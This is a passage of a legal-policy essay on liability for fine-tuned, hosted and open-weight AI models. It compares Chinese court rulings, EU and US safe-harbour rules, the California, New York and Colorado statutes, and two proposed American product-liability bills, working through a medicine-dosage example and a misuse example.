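The claimant asked for 300,000 yuan (about $42,000) and received 30,000. The court also ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and add-ons, but refused to order a wider deletion of user data. The claimant appealed, arguing that the platform had also competed unfairly. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court rejected this argument in December 2024 and upheld the award. The appeal judges gave the platform more credit for its late precautions, which they took as a sign that it had not set out to gain an unfair advantage. They expected a platform to identify and remove infringing material promptly, and to have suitable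 terms of use, guidance for users and effective monitoring. Hogan Lovells concludes that the duty of care should vary with a platform's ability to manage the information it holds.

A platform can meet that duty. In November 2025 a court in Shanghai held a user liable for infringing copyright in a character called Medusa but cleared the AI platform. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains that the platform had copyright terms in its user agreement and a complaint system, and that the court found no evidence the platform was at fault.

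The Ultraman reasoning would apply most easily to an injury if a platform promoted a dangerous add-on, for instance by recommending a "dosage assistant" on its homepage without checking it. It would apply less easily to a repository that lists a million files and recommends none. A wrong dose is also harder to spot than a picture of Ultraman, and may be discovered only when an expert tests the model. The Hangzhou courts did not decide how the platform should share liability with the base model's developer or with the user who trained the add-on.

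### Legal shields for storing and running a model

The platform in Hangzhou unsuccessfully invoked a safe-harbour defence, which protects online services from liability for what their users upload. European and American law have similar protections, both designed for services that carry other people's words and pictures.

The EU's Digital Services Act protects a company from liability for information it stores at a user's request if it does not know the information is illegal and acts promptly once it finds out. A repository that stores a developer's weights fits this description fairly well, although an unsafe model is not obviously "illegal" information. Recital 38 of the product liability directive preserves this protection for platforms that are only intermediaries in sales between traders and consumers. A platform that acts as a manufacturer, importer or distributor has the same liability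 as any other company in that role.

The liability shield probably does not cover a cloud company that runs a model from its own catalogue. If the model tells a patient to take ten tablets, the company's computers generated that answer, and no user asked the company to store it. A company that rents out servers is closer to a storage service, because the customer chooses and installs the model.

In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A repository could argue that the weights are the developer's information, and the claimant would answer that the complaint is about supplying a defective product. A California appeals court accepted an argument like the claimant's in *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), in which a customer said that a laptop battery from an outside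 seller had exploded and burned her. The court held that section 230 did not protect Amazon because her claim rested on Amazon's role in the sale. The distinction is harder to draw for a repository because the published information and the alleged product are the same file.

Section 230 does not protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating the information at issue. A cloud company could argue that the developer's weights and the user's question determined the answer, and that the company added nothing. This is a better argument than OpenAI could make about a model it trained, but the answer still did not exist until the cloud company's machines produced it. The argument gets weaker if the company adds its own instructions or filters, or compresses the weights to run them more cheaply, because each can change the answer.

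Even without section 230, a claimant must show that the host belongs to the chain of distribution. In *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control sold on Amazon by an outside seller. The Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon was not a seller because it had never owned the remote control, even though it had stored and shipped it. A cloud company that serves free weights could make a similar argument in Texas. In California, *Bolger* would help the patient, because that court considered how much Amazon controlled the sale and earned from it. The proposed federal AI LEAD Act has its own rule for developers whom a claimant cannot reach.

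### A dosage app built on a Chinese model

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a general model in 2027. A German firm fine-tunes it to recommend medicine doses, a French cloud company runs the fine-tuned model, and a Dutch pharmacy app shows a patient a dose several times too high.

The developer's location makes little difference if the app company or the German firm can pay, because both are manufacturers inside the EU and the patient can claim the full sum from either.

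If both are insolvent, the patient could turn to the developer, which may be liable if the original model made the same mistake and its release was commercial. The patient would then look for the developer's EU representative. If the developer has none, perhaps because the model qualified for the AI Act's open-source relief, the French cloud company is the most promising defendant. The patient could sue it as the maker of a defective component, whether the error came from the original training or the fine-tuning. Its best defence is that it followed the app company's instructions about which model to run. Hugging Face would probably not have to pay if it only stored the original file.

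The patient has a reason to sue the cloud company even if the others can pay. Suing it would bring its logs under the directive's disclosure duty, and those logs may be the only full record of the model's output.

The patient may not know that a Chinese model was involved. Cursor's customers learned about Kimi because somebody noticed a name in a web address, and a pharmacy app's patients are unlikely to look for such clues. A court can order the app company to reveal which model it used. The three-year period for suing starts only when the patient knows, or should know, which company is liable, but the ten-year limit runs regardless. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House committees recommended a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of what a product contains. The committees were concerned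 about national security, but an injured person could use the same list to find out whose model gave the answer.

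## State laws from California's SB 1047 onward

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made the developer of a very large AI model partly responsible for altered copies of it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The laws that California, New York and Colorado have enacted since then require much less, and state attorneys general, not injured people, enforce them. The exception is California's AB 316, which limits what defendants can argue in ordinary damages suits.

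### Altered copies under SB 1047

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027, this meant models whose training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing power. The compute threshold was initially ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and a state agency could have changed it from 2027.

The bill also covered "covered model derivatives", which were copies of a covered model in any of these forms:

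- an unmodified copy;
- a copy that someone had altered after training by a method other than fine-tuning;
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million;
- a copy that someone had combined with other software.

Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken on all of a developer's duties. For the smallest covered model, that threshold was 30 percent of the original compute, close to the European Commission's one-third threshold. But California's threshold was a fixed amount of compute, so a company modifying a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would have become the developer of the new model by adding just over 3 percent.

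The compute threshold would usually have mattered more than the cost threshold. On the Commission's assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chip, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 17 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $34 million, so a modifier that passed the compute threshold would have spent far more than the $10 million cost threshold.

The $10 million figure also appears in the definition of a derivative, where it makes little sense. Read literally, the definition would have excluded a copy that someone fine-tuned for $1,000, although most fine-tuned copies are similarly cheap to make. The drafters probably meant to include every copy fine-tuned for less than the developer threshold. A court might have read the clause that way, or treated a cheaply fine-tuned copy as a derivative once somebody built it into an app. The mistake would have mattered less before release, because the developer's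 safety tests had to address every "post-training modification", including cheap fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

### Duties before and after release

SB 1047 was about "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from conduct by a model with little human oversight that would be one of certain crimes if a person did it. The definition included other harms of similar severity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

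SB 1047 would have required the developer of a covered model to assess, before release, whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and to take reasonable care to build in safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. These duties would have extended to derivatives, including those later controlled by third parties. A developer that knew people could easily remove its safeguards would have had to take that into account before publishing the weights.

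After release, the developer's duties depended much more on control. It had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but this covered only training and the models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", so it did not have to switch off copies on other people's computers. Its cybersecurity duties also excluded derivatives it did not control. Operators of large computing clusters, however, had to be able to cut off any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. A cloud company might therefore have had to stop a copy that the developer could not reach, though this rule would not have affected someone running a model on a few rented chips.

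The standard of reasonable care resembled negligence. A court would have considered how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted audit report.

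SB 1047 would have let the California attorney general sue for damages, punitive damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, bodily harm or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

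The bill would have voided any licence term that passed this liability from a developer to the people who downloaded its model. Courts could also have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability. That rule would probably not have applied to an independent university that published a model funded by a company, as happened with the first versions of Stable Diffusion.

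SB 1047 gave injured people no express right to sue, but it preserved their claims under other laws. It would have done little for the patient in the dosage example, because one wrong dose falls far short of a critical harm. The worker in the misuse example might have benefited indirectly. If the developer had published its weights despite an unreasonable risk of catastrophic attacks on infrastructure, and the stranger had used the capability behind that risk to break into the factory, the attorney general could have sought a penalty even though only one person was hurt. The worker would still have needed a negligence claim to get compensation, but could have cited the audit report and the developer's test records.

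### The open-source objection and the veto

Many technology bills assume that one company makes a product and controls both its distribution and what happens to it afterward. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, points out that open-source development often does not work that way. Open-source developers objected to SB 1047 for this reason. A law that required developers to switch off downloaded copies, or to supervise everyone who alters them, would in practice forbid publishing weights.

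The objection was strongest against the early drafts. In one, the California Legislature asked developers to determine before training whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability. Few developers could do that for any powerful model, let alone one that other people would later fine-tune. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an early version that also covered some models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

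Legislators amended the bill at least five times between June and late August 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). The final version required reasonable care instead of near certainty, limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, and made large-scale fine-tuners responsible for their own models. It also reserved a seat for the open-source community on the nine-member board that would approve changes to the thresholds.

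The final bill still required developers to consider altered copies before publishing a model. This duty would have discouraged some releases, and developers cannot predict every technique that strangers will invent. But the bill required only reasonable care, and only the developer can decide whether to publish. It was therefore much less restrictive of open-weight models than the early drafts.

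Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024). He argued that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings. Open-source developers had mostly wanted the bill to cover less, but a bill that fully met Newsom's criticism might have covered more of their models.

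### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for a new bill, SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it does not forbid them from releasing a dangerous model or require them to be able to shut one down.

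New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025. She signed an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of its definitions from SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

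Under both laws, a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. But a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model, but neither company seems to be a frontier developer. The state could argue that the second company's total includes the original training, as the frontier model's does, but that is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the company itself used the computing power.

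Even a company that modifies models as ambitiously as Cursor does would therefore be a frontier developer only if its own training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuners are outside both laws. Unlike SB 1047, neither law expressly requires the original developer to assess altered copies, although a serious assessment of catastrophic risk would have to consider them.

The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer's framework must describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. The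 law leaves it to each large developer to explain in its framework when a modification counts as substantial.

Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A developer therefore has the same duty to report on its model whether it publishes the weights or offers an API. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering, but this cybersecurity requirement doesn't apply to published weights.

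An open licence also complicates the duty to report incidents. Reportable incidents include unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. If the stranger in the misuse example fine-tunes a hosted frontier model in breach of the developer's terms, the worker's injury could qualify. The developer would then have 15 days from discovery to report it in California, or 72 hours in New York. If the developer had published the weights under Apache 2.0, the same injury might not count, because the licence authorises modification.

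| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuner becomes a developer | Above 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $10 million | Apparently only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP | As in SB 53 |
| Published weights | No duty to shut down copies outside the developer's control | Same reporting on models as for an API; security rules for unreleased weights only | As in SB 53 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, and a state office for filing duties |
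| Main penalties | Up to 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Right of an injured person to sue under the law | None stated | None | Expressly none |

SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its report does not face them. New York originally set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state or face a penalty of $1,000 for each day it is missing. The state exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research.

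Both laws leave an injured person's other claims intact. In a negligence suit, the plaintiff could use the developer's framework to show that the developer had recognised a danger and promised precautions it never took. The New York law also preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. A developer that published its weights would use that argument against someone who modified the model, though it could do so in an ordinary negligence case even without the provision.

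### No "the AI did it" defence

AB 316 became law on 13 October 2025 (CalMatters, *AB 316*, 2025) and has applied since 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the claimant's alleged harm (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

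As introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) covered only defendants who had "developed or used" AI. Legislators later added "modified", which prevents a fine-tuner from arguing that it did neither. The statute has no compute threshold, so it covers a hobbyist who alters a small model as well as the largest developer. It also does not distinguish between published weights and hosted access. A cloud company that runs a model probably "uses" it, but a repository that only stores the weights might not.

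In the dosage example, neither the developer, the fine-tuning firm nor the app company could escape liability by arguing that the model chose the wrong dose on its own. But the patient would still have to prove negligence or a defect, because AB 316 creates no new claim. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, and can offer evidence that others were at fault. The developer could therefore blame the fine-tuning firm's training data, and the firm could blame the original model.

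The arguments AB 316 forbids may differ little from those it permits. Suppose the firm trained the model only on accurate medical texts, and this unexpectedly weakened a safeguard against dangerous doses. The firm could not argue that the model acted independently, but it could use much the same evidence to argue that no careful company would have foreseen the change. AB 316 makes even less difference in the misuse example, because the stranger directed the attack and no defendant needs to claim that the model acted alone.

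### Colorado and changes of use

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan, insurance or medical care.

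Under the Colorado law, a modification is "intentional and substantial" if someone deliberately makes a change that materially alters the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. A company that modifies a decision-making system in this way, so that the system falls under the law, becomes a developer. The earlier developer no longer counts as a developer if an unaffiliated company changes the system's use. The maker of a component also does not count as one if someone builds the component into a system covered by the law without the maker's actual knowledge.

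A firm that downloads a general model and spends $500 on fine-tuning it to rank job applicants is a developer under the Colorado law, while the company that published the model probably is not. If that company had advertised the model for hiring and the firm had only adapted it to hiring nurses, the company would probably remain responsible too. The amount of computing power makes no difference in either case. This purpose-based test fits how companies use open-weight models better than a compute threshold does, but it misses a modifier who makes a system more dangerous without changing its purpose.

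The actual-knowledge rule also gives developers a reason not to ask what their customers are building. Moonshot could not easily claim not to know what Cursor was building. The law separately exempts general chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for important decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids such use. Chae and colleagues found that most popular open-weight models have no such policy.

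Developers must tell the businesses that use their systems about intended uses, known risks and the kinds of training data. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The law creates no new private right to sue, but it clarifies how courts assign fault in existing discrimination cases, according to BillTrack50 (2026). It also voids contract clauses that would reimburse a company for its own discriminatory use of the technology, as Holland & Knight (2026) explain. The patient in the dosage example complains of a physical injury, not unfair access to care, so the law would add little to an ordinary tort claim.

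### An exemption based on the licence

California took a different approach in its law on children's ages, the Digital Age Assurance Act. From 1 January 2027, the Act requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup and pass an age range to apps. Apple or Microsoft can do this easily, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may have no user accounts.

After Linux developers and the digital rights group EFF objected, legislators passed AB 1856 to amend the Act. The amended definition of "operating system provider" excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. The bill names no particular licence. It passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 69–0, according to CyberInsider (2026). California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1856* (2026) became law on 10 September.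 Slater reports that Colorado took a similar approach in its own age-signal law.

The Act does not govern liability for AI models, but legislators could copy its technique. A distributor can tell from its licence whether it is exempt, without estimating compute or proving that its work is non-commercial. The technique could also exempt far more than the EU's rules. A similar clause for AI would cover OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has an Apache 2.0 licence, even if OpenAI released it to attract paying customers. Meta's Llama licence might qualify too, unless a court decided that its restrictions kept recipients from freely modifying and redistributing the model.

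The exemption makes sense for age checks because a project without accounts cannot easily collect its users' ages. But a developer that uses a permissive licence may still be able to test its model before publishing it. Slater argues that open-source developers' duties should match what they know and control, and he does not favour a general exemption for them. His approach would excuse them from monitoring downloaded copies but not necessarily from checking the weights before release.

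### Federal preemption

A valid federal law can override, or preempt, a conflicting state law. Congress had not passed a general law preempting state AI laws by late November 2026. The main attempts so far have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

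President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules would impliedly preempt state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's original AI law, but the state replaced it before any court ruled.

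A bipartisan congressional draft from June 2026 would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, now back the FRONTIER Act, which is pending. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed a version that would let states keep rules more protective than the federal ones.

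SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall within those three areas, so the bill could displace much of both unless Trahan's version prevails. Ordinary negligence and product liability claims should survive, because the bill preserves generally applicable law. AB 316's survival is less certain because it applies only to AI, but it would probably survive too, since it restricts a defence in court and requires no reports or audits. Separate pending federal bills on AI liability deal directly with who must pay an injured person.

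## Two American bills on who is the manufacturer

American courts have not yet decided who is the manufacturer of an AI model that one company published and another altered. Two proposals, neither of which is law, would settle much of the question by statute. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (July 2026) is a template for state bills from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

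Both bills would make AI a product, so a defendant could no longer argue, as Character Technologies did in *Garcia*, that its software is a service. The bills differ on what happens to a developer's liability once someone else fine-tunes its model.

### Who counts as a developer

The AI LEAD Act has no compute threshold. It covers almost any software that uses algorithms to make or assist predictions, recommendations or decisions. A developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for personal or commercial use, or for use by others. A university that posts weights for other researchers is therefore a developer, although it would probably escape product liability under existing American law.

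"Owns" is the oddest word in the list, because it would make a clinic that bought a diagnostic system outright the system's developer, even if the clinic wrote none of it. The drafters presumably did not mean to include every buyer, since another clause says that a deployer that licenses a system is not liable "solely by reason of ownership or use".

A fine-tuner who substantially modifies a model becomes a developer under the bill. Someone who makes a smaller change is arguably a developer too, because the bill also covers those who design a model, and its definition of "design" includes choosing training data and fine-tuning. A fine-tuner would object that this reading makes the words "substantially modifies" pointless. But without this reading, many fine-tuners would not be developers, because few changes to an open-weight model meet the bill's definition of a substantial modification.

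The Future of Life Institute defines a "frontier AI developer" as a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or that develops, maintains or controls a "frontier AI model". The compute figure is in brackets so that each state can choose its own, but it may not matter much because the definition of a frontier model doesn't mention compute. The model must be able to work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption to infrastructure if it ran without meaningful human control. Many ordinary chatbots might qualify. A firm that fine-tunes such a model and controls the result could also be a frontier developer, unless the model was designed and deployed for only one well-defined task.

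### When a change shifts liability

Under the AI LEAD Act, a substantial modification is a deliberate change by a deployer that alters the product's purpose, function, design or manner of use, and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated when the product left its control. Changes that only reduce risk do not count.

The first condition is a problem for open-weight models. An MIT or Apache 2.0 licence authorises everyone to modify the weights, so on a literal reading no change to a model under such a licence is a substantial modification. The EU directive's wording on consent raises the same problem. A developer could write a licence that forbids fine-tuning for medical dosing, but a developer that bans a change has evidently anticipated it. A hosted model never leaves the developer's control, and a customer who fine-tunes it through the API is using a service the developer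 built for that purpose.

A substantial modification protects the developer only from liability for harm "solely caused" by the modification. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a general model on veterinary records, which nobody anticipated, and this doubles a dosing error already in the original. The fine-tuning made the harm worse but was not its only cause, so the developer has no defence.

The "solely caused" defence also applies to only one of the bill's four claims, strict liability for a defective product that is "unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The other three are for careless design, careless warnings, and breaking an express promise about the product. A developer that tested its model carelessly would therefore have to answer the negligence claim on its merits.

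Even so, a developer that publishes sound weights is less exposed to liability than the narrow defence suggests. For strict liability, the claimant must prove that the product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution". If a fine-tuner later introduces an error, the developer can show that the original weights did not contain it.

The model bill calls the equivalent change a "substantial alteration". The alteration must materially change the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen at release or the last update, and it must be the proximate cause of the harm. If both conditions hold, the person who made the change becomes the manufacturer for that harm.

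A list of exclusions then removes most everyday changes from the definition. It covers routine fine-tuning, writing prompts, connecting the model to a set of documents, and using the model in a way covered by its documentation. The last exclusion is for any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable".

That last exclusion leaves very little of the exception for published weights, because every developer knows that people fine-tune downloaded models and strip out their safeguards. A developer would argue that the exclusion applies only if it could have foreseen the particular change, not just that somebody would change something. For example, it is easy to foresee that a firm will fine-tune a model for medicine, but hard to foresee a misplaced decimal point in the firm's training data. The argument might work for an unusual modification, but not for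 the decimal point if the fine-tuning was otherwise routine, because the exclusion for routine fine-tuning does not depend on what the developer could foresee.

The exception would apply to a technique invented after the release that gave the model an ability nobody had reason to expect. Cursor's retraining of Kimi K2.5 is a harder case. It used about three times as much compute as the original training, which is not routine, but Moonshot had authorised Cursor to use the model and could expect Cursor to change it.

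### Who has to prove what

The model bill requires the developer to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that a substantial alteration occurred and was the proximate cause of the harm. A developer that hosts its model can look up what a customer did, but one that published the weights has to prove what a stranger did to a copy it has never seen. If the evidence is lost, that developer remains the manufacturer.

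The AI LEAD Act does not specify who must prove a substantial modification. A court would probably require the developer to prove it, since the developer benefits from the defence. The claimant must prove everything else, but in a claim for careless design, a jury may infer a defect without identifying a specific fault if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and did not result solely from something else. This would help a patient who cannot explain how a model arrived at a wrong dose, though the developer could argue that the accident resulted solely from the fine-tuning.

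Section 5 of the model bill also covers models with several frontier developers. It treats all of the following as manufacturers: the company that trained the base model, a company that materially improved it, and any developer whose release of the weights enabled the harmful deployment. The bill does not explain how this rule fits with the exception for substantial alterations. A developer would argue that the exception must override this rule, because otherwise it would have no purpose. A claimant would point out that the rule contains no exception.

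A manufacturer is liable only if the model was defective, and here too the model bill puts developers that publish weights at a disadvantage. It directs courts to consider whether people could monitor the model and intervene in real time, whether the developer controlled access, whether it could update or withdraw the model, and whether the safeguards were reasonably robust against removal by fine-tuning. A developer that publishes weights gives up most of these controls. It can still do well on another factor by testing the model with the safeguards removed before release.

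Developers would have to keep test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behaviour for at least six years after release. If relevant records are missing, a court may, but need not, draw a conclusion against the developer. The bill makes no allowance for a developer that never had the logs because the model ran on someone else's computer, but it would be unfair for a court to draw that conclusion where the developer could not have collected the records.

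### Standing in for a developer that nobody can reach

Section 302 of the AI LEAD Act lets a court make the deployer pay whatever the developer would have owed when the developer is outside the jurisdiction of American courts, cannot pay its debts, or cannot be held to account for some other reason. Durbin and Hawley's summary of their bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, describes the deployer as standing in for the developer.

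Suppose an American clinic downloads a Chinese model and runs it unaltered on its own machines, and a defect in the model injures a patient. Normally a deployer is liable under the bill only if it substantially modified the model or intentionally misused it, and the clinic did neither. But if no American court can reach the developer, the clinic may have to pay for the defect in the developer's place, however carefully it used the model. The clinic can then seek reimbursement, but only from the developer that the courts could not reach.

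American companies that use Chinese weights without a contract, as the House committees found Airbnb and DoorDash doing, would therefore take on the developer's liability. A cloud company that runs the weights for its customers also "operates" the model and could be held liable in the developer's place. A repository that only stores the files probably could not. The bill does not specify which deployer takes the developer's place when there are several. The same rule applies when the developer is a bankrupt American start-up or an anonymous volunteer.

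The EU's rule is gentler because a distributor can avoid liability by naming its supplier in time. An American deployer gets out of the case only if it isn't liable for its own conduct and the developer is a party to the case, is subject to the court's jurisdiction and can pay.

The patient still has to prove the case against the absent developer. A claim that the Chinese company tested its model carelessly depends on records in China, and the clinic has no better access to them than the patient does. A claim that the model is defective is more practical because both sides' experts can download the weights and test them.

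The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States before making an AI system available there. The agent, who must be a permanent resident, would accept legal papers on the developer's behalf. The attorney general would keep a public list of agents and could ask a court to stop a developer without one from deploying its systems. The patient could serve the complaint on the agent but would get no money from the agent if the developer refused to pay. A court order also would not affect copies of the weights that Americans had already downloaded.

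The model bill makes developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable for a defective model if each one's conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. It has no stand-in rule. "Distributor" expressly includes a business that hosts a model, so a repository could be liable. A clinic that used the model to treat a patient could have to pay a foreign developer's share as well as its own. The AI LEAD Act's clause on joint fault is muddled. It makes a developer and deployer "jointly and severally liable" but only for the portion of harm each caused, which is the opposite of what the term normally means.

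### Indemnities and disclaimers

The model bill voids any contract term that requires another company in the chain to indemnify a frontier developer, meaning to cover the developer's liability under the bill. According to the bill's findings, developers routinely shift liability by contract to businesses that have little ability to test the underlying model. A developer may still promise to indemnify its customers. Defendants can also recover from one another according to how much each contributed to the harm.

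The AI LEAD Act does not mention indemnities in favour of developers. It prohibits terms that waive a claimant's rights or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm. An indemnity might still be enforceable, because the injured person can collect from the developer, which then recovers the money from its customer.

The same prohibition could affect the "as is" disclaimers in open licences. A developer would argue such a disclaimer is reasonable for something it gives away. If a court disagreed, the disclaimer would be unenforceable and the developer might be sued for including it, because the bill allows suits over prohibited terms as well as injuries. The model bill simply voids any term that waives or limits claims under it.

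Both bills would apply to weights already in circulation, so an American developer could become liable under new rules for copies it can no longer correct. The AI LEAD Act would govern any suit filed after its enactment, even if the injury happened before enactment. The model bill would cover injuries that occur on or after its effective date, regardless of when the developer released the AI model. In Europe, by contrast, the 1985 rules still govern most weights published before December 2026.

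### The two examples under both bills

In the dosage example, the firm that fine-tuned the model is probably a developer under the AI LEAD Act because fine-tuning is part of design. The app company is a developer of its own app. Under the model bill, the firm might argue that its dosing model is exempt because it performs only one task. The patient would answer that the underlying model was designed for many tasks.

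The bills differ most when the developer published sound weights and the firm introduced the wrong dose. Under the AI LEAD Act, the strict liability claim against the developer fails because the product was not defective when the developer distributed it. Under the model bill, the developer remains the manufacturer because the fine-tuning was routine. The developer's best argument is that the firm's bad data, not the developer's conduct, was the proximate cause of the injury. That argument might well succeed, but the patient has a better chance than under the AI LEAD Act of keeping the developer, a defendant with money, in the case.

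If the original model made the same mistake, the developer could be liable under both bills. It could also be liable in the hosted version even if the firm's data caused the error, because the developer trained the altered model on its own computers and supplied the wrong answer from them.

In the misuse example, the stranger's removal of the safeguards does not protect the developer under either bill. Under the AI LEAD Act, this is because the developer could anticipate the change and the model could already hack before it. Under the model bill, it is because the developer should have known that publishing the weights would enable the change. The worker must still prove that the model was defective and that the stranger's crime did not break the chain of causation. The model bill makes the defect easier to prove by treating fragile safeguards as a sign of one.

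The AI LEAD Act's stand-in rule doesn't help the worker if the developer is foreign and the stranger ran the weights at home. The stranger is then the only deployer, and has no money.

| Situation | AI LEAD Act | Model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose only in the fine-tuned version of published weights | Firm and app company; probably not the developer | Firm and app company; developer remains a manufacturer and may be liable |
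| Wrong dose in the original published weights | Developer may be liable too | Developer may be liable too |
| Wrong dose from the firm's data, hosted model | Developer probably liable too | Developer probably liable too |
| Attack with published weights, developer within reach | Claim against the developer, if the worker proves a defect | Stronger claim, because fragile safeguards count as evidence of a defect |
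| Attack with published weights, developer out of reach | Only the stranger | Possibly the repository, if hosting the file was a proximate cause |
| Attack through an American cloud company, developer out of reach | Cloud company can stand in for the developer | Cloud company, if its own conduct was a proximate cause |

### Control and the choice to publish

The model bill can hold a developer responsible for changes it could foresee but not prevent. Many people in open-source software think liability should depend on control instead. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source web publishing system Drupal, argues for this in *Responsibility follows control*. Drupal is not to blame when someone uses its code to run a fraudulent website. It does control how it handles security flaws, so it keeps a reported flaw private until a fix is ready and then tells site owners to upgrade.

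Buytaert would divide responsibility for AI in the same way, among the companies that release models or build on them, repositories, and users. Repositories would be responsible for accurate information about where a file came from, and users for deliberate misuse. Slater likewise wants obligations to reflect an actor's "actual knowledge and control". In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter defending open-weight models and asking policymakers for targeted measures against genuine risks. It doesn't make their argument wrong, but Nvidia and Microsoft both gain when more people run free models, because Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out computing power.

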